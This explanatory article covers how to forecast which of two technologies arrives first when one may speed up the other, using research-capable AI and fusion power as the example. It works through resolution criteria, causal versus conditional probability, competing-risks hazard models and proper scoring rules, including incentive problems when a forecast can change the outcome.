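# Forecasting which technology arrives first when one may cause the other

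## What is being forecast: order, condition and effect

Technology forecasting assigns dates or probabilities to inventions that do not yet exist. Forecasters often must consider two inventions together, because people want to know which will arrive first, or what will follow once one exists. This is harder when one invention may speed up the other. Artificial intelligence is the leading current example, since many researchers expect AI systems that can do science to speed up discoveries in other fields.

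Fusion power is one of those fields. A fusion plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, but nobody has built a working one yet. Only one machine has achieved net fusion energy, meaning that the fuel gave off more energy than went into heating it, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that expects its own machine, SPARC, to be next. The company raised another $1 billion in July 2026 to support its work towards a commercial plant, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026).

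Suppose someone asks whether research-capable AI (AI that can carry out scientific research by itself) or a working fusion plant will come first, and adds that the AI will probably speed up the fusion. People do ask this. The writer of a post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, compared the state of the two fields at a time when the largest AI projects cost tens of millions of dollars. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, and the writer concluded that it was no closer than commercial fusion. On Manifold, a website where people bet mostly play money on future events, users trade on *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?*

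The remark about AI and fusion raises four separate questions: which comes first, how likely fusion is if the AI arrives, how much difference the AI makes to fusion, and how long fusion takes to follow. A forecaster could, without contradiction, be 95% sure that research-capable AI will come first and also believe that it will make no difference to fusion, because they think the delays come from steel, magnets and building permits.

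### Making a question resolvable

Forecasters can learn how accurate they are only from questions that somebody can later settle. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters, a question resolves when the administrators record its answer and the forecasters receive their scores. A question with two possible answers normally resolves Yes or No. If nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because news reports conflict, the administrators resolve it as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, they annul it. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

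Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria, its written terms, to a legal contract. Two careful readers should understand the criteria the same way, because otherwise one may get a poor score through no fault of their own.

"AGI" and "fusion" are too loose for a contract of that sort. The Manifold question defines fusion exactly, as a reactor running continuously for at least 24 hours at engineering breakeven, the point at which a plant generates as much electricity as it uses. SPARC could achieve net fusion energy without meeting this definition, because net fusion energy leaves out the electricity that runs the rest of the machine. The same page defines AGI far more vaguely, as an ability to learn and to apply intelligence to many kinds of problem "much like a human being", so two traders could disagree about whether a system qualified.

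The wordings below therefore use two events that an outsider could check. Event A stands for research-capable AI and event B for fusion power.

Event A occurs when a national physics laboratory publishes a blind comparison of at least 50 research projects in which outside judges rate an AI system's work at least as highly as staff scientists' work in half the projects or more. Event B occurs when a fusion plant runs continuously for at least 24 hours at engineering breakeven or better.

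The drawback of a precise definition is that event A never happens if no laboratory runs the comparison, however capable the AI is. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes uses a Resolution Council instead, a person or group with authority to decide the answer. The question can then be resolved without the test, but forecasters must predict the council's judgement as well as the technology.

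### Four questions

A race question asks which of two events happens first.

> Will event A happen before event B? The question resolves Yes if A happens first, and No if B happens first or if neither has happened by 31 December 2045.

The final clause is the neither rule, which sets how the question resolves if neither event happens. The organisers could instead annul the question in that case, and a sensible forecaster would then give a different probability. The Manifold question has no deadline and no neither rule, so it stays open until one of the technologies arrives. The link between A and B also changes the odds in a race, in ways that take some calculation.

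A conditional question asks how likely B is given that A is observed to happen. Event A is then the condition.

> If event A happens by 31 December 2032, will event B happen by 31 December 2040?

Organisers usually cancel a conditional question if its condition fails. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that pairs a question assuming A happens with one assuming it does not. In one pair, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if the search engine Bing won 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it did not. Only the half of the pair whose condition matches events counts towards a score. For example, a pair could cover whether it will rain tomorrow, given rain or no rain today. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the half that assumed a dry day, and if tomorrow is then dry, the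 other half resolves No.

Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, rules out any condition whose criteria overlap with those of the final question. For example, "An AI system designs a fusion plant that works" would be useless as a condition for event B because it already includes B.

An effect question asks how much A's arrival itself changes the chance or date of B, other things being equal. In its pure form it has no resolution. Event A will either have happened by 2032 or not, and nobody will be able to look at the other history to compare. A resolvable version needs a stand-in, and expert judgement is one candidate:

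> If event A happens by 31 December 2032 and event B follows by 31 December 2040, how many years earlier will B have happened than it would have without A? The organisers choose nine fusion engineers now and poll them one year after B. The question resolves to their median estimate.

Anyone who answers this question is forecasting what nine engineers will believe about the effect, and the engineers may be wrong. An experiment would give more reliable evidence on a narrower question. Organisers could randomly assign an AI research system to 20 of 40 fusion teams and ask forecasters whether those 20 will complete more of their planned milestones within a year than the other 20. Counting the milestones would settle that question, but it would not show how much sooner a fusion plant would run.

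A gap question asks how long after A's arrival B follows.

> How many months after event A will event B happen? The organisers annul the question if A has not happened by 31 December 2035, or if B happens before A. If B has not happened within 20 years after A, the question resolves to "more than 240 months".

A gap question can also take a yes-or-no form. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) concerns fusion's share of the world's energy, a much more demanding condition than a single working plant. The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, but if AGI arrived in 2033, the five years would run until 2038. Metaculus treats listed dates as approximate, so the administrators could wait to resolve it, but a question writer does better to set a deadline for A that leaves time for the whole gap before the resolution date.

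A short gap between two events does not imply that the first had a large effect on the second. Suppose fusion engineers are on course to finish a plant in 2036 whatever happens in AI, and event A comes in 2035. The gap is one year, but event A has no effect on when the plant is finished.

### Seeing A and bringing A about

A storm is more likely when the mercury in a barometer drops, but forcing the mercury down by hand does not cause a storm. Low air pressure causes both the drop in the mercury and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example, which shows the difference between "B is likely if we see A" and "A makes B likely".

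P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, which equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. Philosophers once hoped to define a cause as anything that raises the probability of its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this definition fails for two reasons. First, if A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable, so we cannot tell from the probabilities which is the cause. Second, a third factor that affects both events, called a common cause, can make each event raise the other's probability even when neither affects the other, as in the weather example.

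The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a notation for the distinction. In Pearl (2019), *Probabilistic Reasoning*, the example is a garden sprinkler. A person who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained. A person who turns it on can infer nothing about the season. Pearl writes do(A) for bringing A about, so P(B | do(A)) is the chance of B when somebody makes A happen. If a common cause C is the only thing that links the two events from behind, one finds the chance of B given A separately for each state of C, and then averages the results according to how probable each state is:

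P(B | do(A)) = Σ P(B | A, C) × P(C), summed over the states of C.

Some invented numbers show how far the two quantities can part. Assume that AI does nothing at all for fusion, but that computing power helps both. Computing power is either plentiful or scarce, with equal chances. If it is plentiful, event A has an 80% chance and event B a 60% chance. If it is scarce, each has a 20% chance. Among 100 imagined futures, the counts come out like this:

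| Computing power | Futures with A | Of these, with B | Futures without A | Of these, with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Scarce | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

Fusion arrives in 52% of the futures with research-capable AI and in 28% of those without it. Pearl's formula gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with the AI and the same 40% without it, so the effect is zero. The 52% is still the correct answer to the conditional question, so an electricity company that only wants to know whether to expect fusion once the AI is here should use it. A government deciding whether to pay for AI in order to get fusion should use the zero effect instead, because its payment would bring about the AI without changing the common cause.

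### Ties between two technologies

The simplest link is that A causes B. Research-capable AI might design better magnets or find a way to hold the fuel steady, and engineers would then build a plant sooner. B could also cause A. Cheap fusion electricity could power the data centres where companies train AI, and research-capable AI would then be a sign that fusion had already succeeded.

Early versions of A may already be helping B. Nvidia and Google DeepMind are working on AI that predicts how plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, behaves between pulses of SPARC (Antipov, *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд*, 2026). A digital twin, a computer model of the machine, is to learn from every pulse. In September 2026 the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced that they would connect a British supercomputer to an American AI platform to speed up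 fusion research (UKAEA, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026).

None of these systems is close to reaching event A. Event A is a threshold that a question writer sets on a gradual improvement, so any help AI gives before that threshold is not an effect of crossing it. The effect of A's arrival may therefore be much smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. Fusion could even arrive before A and still have arrived early because of AI.

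The last tie is a common cause, such as computing power or funding. In December 2026 Nvidia said that new software running on 60 of its graphics processors had completed a large fusion simulation in just over four days, compared with four months on 60 systems built on ordinary processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work*. AI developers train their models on chips of the same family, so better chips bring both technologies closer even if neither helps the other.

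Two technologies can be linked in several ways at once, as AI and fusion probably are. The forecasts in a conditional pair do not distinguish between these links. Metaculus suggests such pairs both when one event may lead to the other and when one factor may drive both.

### Scoring a probability

When a question resolves, the organisers can grade the forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. A rule that gives each forecaster the probability they assigned to whatever happened encourages exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a fair die. The chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who honestly reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

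Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does as well. Two strictly proper rules are in common use.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives event B an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if B happens. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the rule because weather forecasters could raise their marks by "playing the system". His original formula, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so the same forecast would score 0.08. Most later writers use the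 single square, including Waghmare and Ziegel in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22. Some statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel, reverse the sign so that lower is better. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast that gave 1% to what happened scores −4.6, and one that gave it 0.1% scores −6.9. Had the forecast been right, moving from 99% to 99.9% would have gained only 0.009.

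Metaculus warns that a score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that even an excellent forecaster puts at 80% fail to happen one time in five. Skill can be judged only over many questions. A forecast of fusion by 2040 gets one score, and only once a fusion plant runs or the deadline passes.

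## How a causal link changes the odds of which comes first

To put odds on which technology arrives first, a forecaster needs to estimate how soon each is likely to arrive. Statisticians often express such an estimate as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If fusion power has a hazard of 0.05 a year, there is roughly a 5% chance of getting a working plant in any year that begins without one. If the hazard stays constant, the chance that fusion has not arrived after t years is e^(−0.05t), and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years.

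The concept of a hazard comes from the study of deaths and breakdowns. A patient can die of several causes and a machine can fail in several ways, but the records contain only the first event and its time. Statisticians call this problem competing risks. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces its study back to 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from other risks of death. The question of which technology arrives first has the same form, with two technologies in place of two causes of death.

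### A speed-up that comes too late to matter

In 1961 the statistician J. E. Freund published a model of two components in which the failure of one changes the hazard of the other. The R documentation page *Freund's (1961) Bivariate Extension of the Exponential Distribution* gives the engines of a two-engine plane and a person's two kidneys as examples. *Estimating Load-Sharing Properties in a Dynamic Reliability System* (Kvam and Peña, 2003) reports that a 1945 study had already applied the idea to yarn, where the strain on the remaining fibres grows each time one breaks.

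The same model fits two technologies if "fails" becomes "arrives". Research-capable AI (A) arrives at rate a, and fusion power (B) arrives at rate b. Once A exists, B's rate becomes k times b. If AI makes no difference to fusion, k is 1, and if AI slows fusion down, perhaps by drawing away its engineers and investors, k is below 1. Freund also let A's rate change when B comes first, which would make sense if cheap fusion electricity powered data centres, but here A's rate stays at a.

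The chance that neither technology has arrived by time t is e^(−(a+b)t). If neither has, the chance that A arrives in the next short interval dt is a dt. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives the chance that A is first:

P(A first) = ∫ a e^(−(a+b)t) dt = a / (a + b), with t running from zero to infinity.

The speed-up k does not appear in these odds because it applies only once A exists, and by then A has already come first. This holds even if the rates are not constant. Abbring and van den Berg (2019), in *Rebuttal of "On Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models"*, showed that the first arrival depends only on the hazards before anything has arrived, whatever their shape. They were defending a method for measuring how a treatment affects how long something lasts, against two critics who had claimed that the method was valid only if the treatment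 had no effect.

For example, if a is 0.10 a year, b is 0.05 a year and k is 10 (all invented values), the chance that A eventually arrives first is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 2/3.

With a ten-year deadline, the chance that at least one technology arrives in time is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. A comes first in two thirds of those cases, so A is first within ten years with probability 52%, B is first with probability 26%, and neither arrives with probability 22%. A forecaster asked whether A will come first should therefore answer 52% if the question resolves No when neither arrives, and 67% if the organisers annul it in that case.

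B's own prospects depend heavily on k. Without any help, fusion has a 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, chance of arriving within ten years. With k = 10 there are two ways for it to arrive in time. It can come first (26%), or it can follow A before the ten years are up (46%). Together they make about 72%. The general formula is

P(B by t) = 1 − e^(−(a+b)t) − a × [e^(−(a+b)t) − e^(−kbt)] / (kb − a − b).

| Speed-up k | A eventually first | B within ten years | Average wait for B |
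|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 33 years |
| 1 | 67% | 39% | 20 years |
| 2 | 67% | 49% | 13 years |
| 10 | 67% | 72% | 8 years |
| 100 | 67% | 77% | 7 years |

Raising k from 10 to 100 adds only five percentage points to fusion's ten-year chance. At k = 10, most of the wait is already for the AI, and a faster fusion programme after the AI arrives cannot shorten that wait. Even if a fusion plant were ready on the day the AI arrived, the ten-year chance would rise only to 78%.

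So even if AI will speed up fusion, that is no reason to think AI will come first. It might be a reason to think fusion will come first, but only if the speedup comes from AI that exists before event A.

### Help from early versions

AI that falls short of event A can already help fusion engineers. *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's model Gemini 4 Argon helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture in fusion theory within hours. It is hard to say how much a theoretical result like this brings forward a plant that still has to be designed, licensed and built. But help of this kind raises b itself, and b affects which technology comes first.

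Suppose early versions of AI double fusion's arrival rate from 0.05 to 0.10 before AI itself arrives. AI's chance of being first falls from 2/3 to 0.10 / 0.20, or 1/2. If the early versions supplied the whole tenfold speed-up, AI's chance would fall to 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%. AI's early influence on fusion can therefore make AI less likely to arrive first, and a stronger influence lowers its chance further.

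Early AI may also speed up work on AI. If it doubles the rates for both AI and fusion, the odds return to 2/3, though both technologies come sooner. Which way the odds shift depends on which rate early AI raises by the larger factor. A forecaster might well expect that to be AI's rate, since AI research happens mostly on computers and a fusion plant needs concrete and steel.

People can also change b just by expecting A. Investors might decline to fund a fusion company today because they think AI will make a better design cheap in five years, which would lower b. Expecting A can also raise b. In 2024 the amateur mathematician Wouter van Doorn took six months off work to do mathematics, partly because AI was improving so fast and he wanted to finish his projects while he was still the better mathematician (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

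### Arriving together

In Freund's model, two technologies never arrive at the same moment. *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (Marshall and Olkin, 1966) presents a model in which they can. Three kinds of shock strike a pair of components at random, each at its own constant rate. One kind destroys only component 1, another only component 2, and the third destroys both at once. The paper's examples include a jet engine that explodes and destroys the neighbouring engine, and two Geiger counters that register the same particle.

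If λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂ are the rates of shocks that bring only A, only B and both, and λ is their sum, the chance of a tie is λ₁₂ / λ. Suppose A arrives alone at a rate of 0.08 a year, B arrives alone at 0.03, and a common shock brings both at 0.02. Each technology keeps the overall rate it had before, 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. The chance that A is strictly first is now 0.08 / 0.13 (62%), the chance that B is strictly first is 23%, and the chance of a tie is 15%.

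If AI has no effect on fusion, the common shock also raises the chance that both technologies arrive within ten years from 25% to 30%, and the chance that neither does from 22% to 27%. Marshall and Olkin proved that a common shock always raises both probabilities when each component's own rate stays the same.

In Freund's model, the arrival of one technology changes when the other is likely to arrive, while in Marshall and Olkin's, an outside event can make both arrive at once. Kvam and Peña find shock models easier to use, but consider Freund-type models more realistic where one component's failure changes how another performs. AI and fusion seem closer to Freund's model, since it is hard to imagine one event that completes both a power station and a blind comparison of physics projects on the same day.

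Ties are much more plausible between two pieces of knowledge. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra had made ten mathematical advances, three of them solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A race question on two of those problems would have needed a clause for ties, as would a question on any two discoveries that one AI system might make in a single run.

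### Correlation without any effect

A common cause may act over decades rather than all at once, speeding up or slowing down both technologies, as plentiful or scarce computing power could. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a fast world, where a is 0.30 and b is 0.15, or a slow world, where a is 0.03 and b is 0.015. A has no effect on B in either world.

B has a 78% chance of arriving within ten years in the fast world and a 14% chance in the slow one. A forecaster should put a 79% chance on being in the fast world if A has arrived by then, and a 6% chance if it has not. Weighting the two worlds by these chances gives B a ten-year chance of 64% if A has arrived by then and 18% if not.

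That is a 46-point difference with no causal effect. In the Freund model with a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and a real tenfold speed-up, B's ten-year chance is 90% if A has arrived by then and 39% if not, a 51-point difference. A conditional pair would therefore look much the same under either model.

A is twice as fast as B in both worlds, so its chance of being first is 2/3 in each. The spread of dates does change. Over ten years, A has a 45% chance of being first and B has a 23% chance, and neither arrives in 32% of cases, compared with 22% before. A forecaster who is unsure how fast the world is should therefore expect more questions to end with neither technology having arrived.

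Uncertainty changes the odds of which technology arrives first when it concerns one technology more than the other. Suppose B's arrival rate b is known to be 0.05, while A's rate a is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.03. A's chance of being first is 86% in one case and 38% in the other, which averages to 62%. Averaging the two rates for A before calculating the chance gives a rate of 0.165 and a chance of 77%, which is wrong because it treats the uncertain rate as known.

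### What records of first arrivals cannot reveal

However many past races we study, we cannot tell whether arrival times depend on one another from records that stop at the first arrival. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*.

Anastasios Tsiatis wrote about experimental animals exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, an animal has a potential survival time, the age at which it would die if that were the only danger. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and the cause of that death. They wanted to use these records to estimate how long the animals would live if one cause were removed, and they usually assumed that the potential times were independent.

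Tsiatis proved that for any set of records, some set of independent potential times would produce exactly the same records. The proof constructs these times by finding the rate at which surviving animals die of each cause at each age, then treating these rates as the hazards of unconnected dangers. The result matches the records even if the dangers were really connected. Tsiatis assumed that the rates were known exactly, so collecting data on more animals would not show whether the dangers were connected.

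The fast and slow worlds illustrate this for technologies. Suppose a historian has records of thousands of planets, half fast and half slow, showing which technology came first and when. Among planets still waiting for either technology, A's average arrival rate starts at 0.165 a year and falls to 0.035 after ten years, because nearly all the fast planets have already had an arrival. B's rate is half of A's throughout. The records would look the same if the two technologies had nothing in common and their hazards happened to decline in this way, so the historian cannot tell whether there was a common cause. Nor can the historian distinguish planets with k = 10 from planets with k = 1, because the records end at the first arrival, before k has any effect.

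Tsiatis gave an example of how misleading the usual assumption of independence can be. An animal exposed only to cause 1 has a hazard of 0.1, so its true chance of reaching age 5 is 61%. The survival times for the two causes are linked, however, and researchers who assumed they were independent would calculate 17% if the link were strong and 47% if it were weaker. Their model would still fit the records, but Tsiatis warned against taking comfort from this, since an independent model that fits always exists.

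Two bounds that the statistician A. V. Peterson published in 1976, and that Lindqvist explains, still limit B's chance of arriving by a given date, whether first or second. That chance is at least B's chance of arriving first by that date, and at most the chance that either technology has arrived by then. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, fusion's ten-year chance is between 26% and 78%. The lower bound corresponds to an AI that ends fusion research, and the upper bound to an AI that builds the plant immediately.

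Narrowing the range requires an assumption about k. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, showed that any dependence between two waiting times can be described as a version of Freund's model in which k may change over time. Assuming that k lies between 1/2 and 2 gives much closer limits, which are 33% and 49% in the fusion example.

Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men with prostate cancer, of whom 113 had died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lung. They estimated the share who would have avoided a fatal heart attack for 51 months if nothing else could have killed them. The estimate was 31% assuming independence, between 26% and 36% with the ratio between 1/2 and 2, and anywhere from 17% to 43% with no assumption. The limits of 1/2 and 2 were not based on the data. Slud and Rubinstein suggested that people who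 know the subject should pick them, so for AI and fusion the answer depends on somebody's opinion of how much AI helps.

Later statisticians found other ways around the theorem, each with a drawback. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, proved that observed differences between cases, such as patients' blood pressure or smoking habits, can reveal the dependence. If the differences are large enough to make one cause of death almost vanish in some patients, researchers can see the other cause acting nearly alone. The method requires that these features multiply the hazards, or stretch time, in a regular way. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) makes no assumptions about the dependence, but gives a range of answers instead of a single one. The position has not changed much since, and *Nonparametric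 regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) states that "Any identifiability result hinges on a set of restrictions."

### A race that happens only once

Tsiatis's historian had unlimited planets, but we will see only one race between AI and fusion, and we will learn little from its result even about the odds of which comes first. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gave A a 2/3 chance of coming first while the other gave it 1/2. If A comes first, the weight we put on the first forecaster's view should rise only from 50% to 57%. We will learn nothing about k from the result.

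The technology that loses the race can still arrive later, and the gap between the two arrivals gives evidence about k, the factor by which the first speeds up the second. Suppose fusion follows research-capable AI by one year. If fusion's baseline rate b is 0.05 per year, a gap of that length is about six times as probable with k = 10 as with k = 1. But short gaps are also common if b was 0.15 all along and AI did nothing for fusion. The one-year gap is only a little more than twice as probable under the tenfold speed-up as under that explanation, so a moderately sceptical forecaster could reasonably remain unconvinced that AI sped up fusion.

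*Dynamically Assigned Treatments* (Abbring and van den Berg, 2002) addresses the same ambiguity in studies of unemployment. When people find work soon after a training course, the course may have helped them, or it may have attracted people who would have found work soon anyway. The method can separate these explanations using only the timing, without knowing what makes some people quicker to find work than others. But it needs a large number of people, some of whom find work before any training. Similarly, the software that estimates the four rates in Freund's model needs some cases in which one component failed first and some in which the other did, while a single race between two technologies can provide only one of these.

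The method also assumes "no anticipation", meaning that nobody's chances change before the treatment starts. A trainee who stops looking for work because a course begins next month breaks this assumption. So do early versions of AI that already help fusion engineers, and investors who wait for better versions. A forecaster could get around the shortage of cases by pooling many pairs of linked technologies from history, but would then have to assume that k was about the same for all of them.

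### How far to trust a constant rate

The simple formulas above all assume that each hazard stays constant until one of the technologies arrives. Under that assumption, fusion would be no closer after thirty years of work than on the first day.

This is more plausible than it sounds for some kinds of discovery. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and solved, and updated the list in 2020. The share still unsolved fell along a smooth exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.6% a year. Bergal cautioned that people may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, and that hard ones may be more famous. There are also few conjectures at the long end of the curve.

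The fit is somewhat surprising because problems differ in difficulty. When the easy ones are solved first, the remaining ones are harder and the average hazard falls. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits the statistician Frank Proschan with introducing this effect in 1963 for mixtures of populations that each have a constant hazard.

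A forecaster's uncertainty has the same consequence. In the example of the two worlds, fusion's average hazard starts at 0.083 a year. If ten years pass without a plant, the slow world becomes more likely and the average falls to 0.043, even though the hazard has not changed in either world. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model of AGI timelines that uses this idea. The model counts each calendar year as one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate. In the simplest such rule, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(n + 2).

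Hazards can also rise when a technology needs several steps in sequence. A fusion team has to achieve net energy, design a plant, get a licence and build it, so a plant is much less likely to arrive next year than in the tenth year. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) examines a mixture in which one part has a constant hazard and the other has the rising hazard of a process that must complete four steps in a row. The overall hazard falls at first and later rises. A similar mixture might describe a technology that arrives either early through a lucky shortcut or late through an ordinary engineering programme.

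New technology can also change a hazard partway through. Between January 2024 and August 2025, mathematicians marked 111 of Erdős's problems as solved on a website that collects them. In January 2026 two young amateurs used a version of GPT-5.2 to solve one for which nobody could find an earlier solution, and many more followed. In May a Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 by itself, for a few hundred dollars each. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who had solved a few dozen of them, stopped trying. Monthly rates can't be compared cleanly from Quanta Magazine's counts, since the site kept adding problems and some of the 111 had been solved years earlier. But a hazard estimated from the 2024 figures was based on the work of human mathematicians, and by the summer of 2026 some of the best of them had left these problems to AI.

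If the hazard rates of the two technologies rise and fall in proportion, these changes don't affect the odds of which technology eventually comes first. As long as A's rate is always twice B's, A has a 2/3 chance of coming first, however uneven the progress. Better chips that speed up both fields by the same factor would not change the odds.

When the hazards change in different ways over time, forecasts with a deadline are affected most. If fusion's hazard stays at 0.05 but AI's starts at zero and rises by 0.02 each year, reaching 0.10 in year five, AI's chance of eventually arriving first is 66%, practically the same as before. Over the first three years, however, fusion is now more likely to arrive first, by 14% to 8%, whereas the constant rates gave AI 24% and fusion 12%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about which technology will eventually arrive first and still disagree sharply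 on a question that closes in 2029.

Steps that nobody can speed up have the opposite effect. Suppose that no fusion plant can run for the first five years, because building one takes that long, and that fusion's hazard is 0.05 after that. A's chance of being first rises from 67% to 80%. A's help also matters less, because multiplying a hazard of zero leaves it at zero. With k = 10, fusion's ten-year chance is 61% instead of 72%. *Extensions of the Freund Distribution with Applications in Reliability Theory* describes models that replace Freund's constant rates with more flexible ones, but a multiplier on the hazard still treats help as taking effect immediately. For fusion, a forecaster may do better to ask which steps AI could shorten and how many years the others would take.

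## Scoring race questions and conditional questions

A forecast about two linked technologies can be hard to grade because the question may never get an answer. The AI may never arrive, or neither technology may exist yet when the organisers want to compare forecasters.

### Grading a question that may be cancelled

When organisers cancel a conditional question, they give every forecaster the same fixed score, normally zero, whatever they reported. Suppose event A has probability q and a forecaster can do nothing to change it. The forecaster's average score on "fusion by 2040 if event A happens by 2032" is

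q × (average score if A happens) + (1 − q) × 0.

The forecaster's report affects only the first term of the expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, that term is best when the report equals the forecaster's real belief about P(B | A), and multiplying it by q, the probability of A, does not change which report is best. So the rule stays proper when the organisers add a cancellation clause, as long as A has some chance of happening.

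A small q weakens the incentive to think hard. Suppose a careful forecaster would conclude that P(B | A) is 40%, and a careless one reports 60%. If A happens, the carelessness adds 0.04 to the Brier score on average. If A has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected increase is just 0.002, and few people will do much research to avoid that. The organisers could multiply the prize by 20 to compensate, but 200 questions with 5% conditions would still leave only about ten graded forecasts per person, too few to separate skill from luck.

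A conditional pair always produces one grade, but with a 5% condition it nearly always goes to the forecast about a world without A.

### When a forecast changes the condition

The argument above fails if the forecaster can affect q. A perfect Brier score is zero, the same as the score for a cancelled question, so a forecaster who expects a penalty if A happens would rather see the question cancelled. A physicist at the laboratory that would run the blind comparison in event A could get the question cancelled by delaying the comparison until 2033. Metaculus' Peer score measures how far a forecaster's log score beats everyone else's, so zero is average and a skilled forecaster would want A to happen.

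The same problem arises without an insider if somebody acts on the forecast. Suppose a government will fund whichever of two fusion plant designs has the higher forecast chance of working. The first design has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the government funds the first design and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster lies and gives the first design 20%, the government funds the second, and the honest 25% forecast for it gets a better average score of 0.19. The first design is never built, so nobody finds out that the 20% was wrong.

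The numbers come from an example in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, which proves more generally that no ordinary scoring rule stays proper for every way a forecast might influence the choice. The proof uses a hypothetical decision-maker who picks the harder-to-predict option whenever the forecaster is honest.

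Boeken and colleagues propose two main solutions. The first uses the fact that if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average Brier score is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the lying forecaster gained by steering the government towards a more predictable plant. The organisers can estimate that term from the results and subtract it, so that an honest forecaster averages zero whichever design the government picks. The estimate needs at least two cases of each condition that occurs, so it could work for forty reactor components but not for the arrival of research-capable AI.

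The other way is to pay the forecaster according to the outcome, for example with a bonus if the funded plant works. The forecaster then wants the government to choose the better design, but has little reason to get the exact probability right. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a proper score that is too small to outweigh the difference between the designs, so the organisers need to know roughly how large that difference is.

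Forecasters have little temptation to lie on a platform with thousands of participants, because one person barely moves the published average. The temptation is more serious when a minister consults a panel of nine.

### The chain rule of the log score

Someone who gives A a 60% chance, and gives B a 40% chance if A happens, has implicitly given 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% to both happening. The log score treats these as the same forecast. If both events happen, the two separate answers earn ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −0.51 − 0.92 = −1.43, and a single 24% forecast earns ln 0.24 = −1.43. This is true for any numbers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

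ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B | A).

The scores also match for the other outcomes if the combined question lists "both", "A without B" and "no A" separately. If A happens without B, the separate answers score ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 = ln 0.36, the same as the combined answer. If A does not happen, the first answer scores ln 0.4 and the cancelled question scores zero, which matches the combined answer's ln 0.4 for "no A". A cancelled question should therefore score zero under the log score.

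The Brier score lacks this property. Suppose a second forecaster gives A a 50% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens, and then both happen. For the combined question, the table uses Brier's original formula, which sums over all three outcomes.

| Forecaster | A | B given A | Log score, either way | Brier, two questions | Brier, one combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | −1.43 | 0.52 | 0.867 |
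| Second | 50% | 50% | −1.39 | 0.50 | 0.875 |

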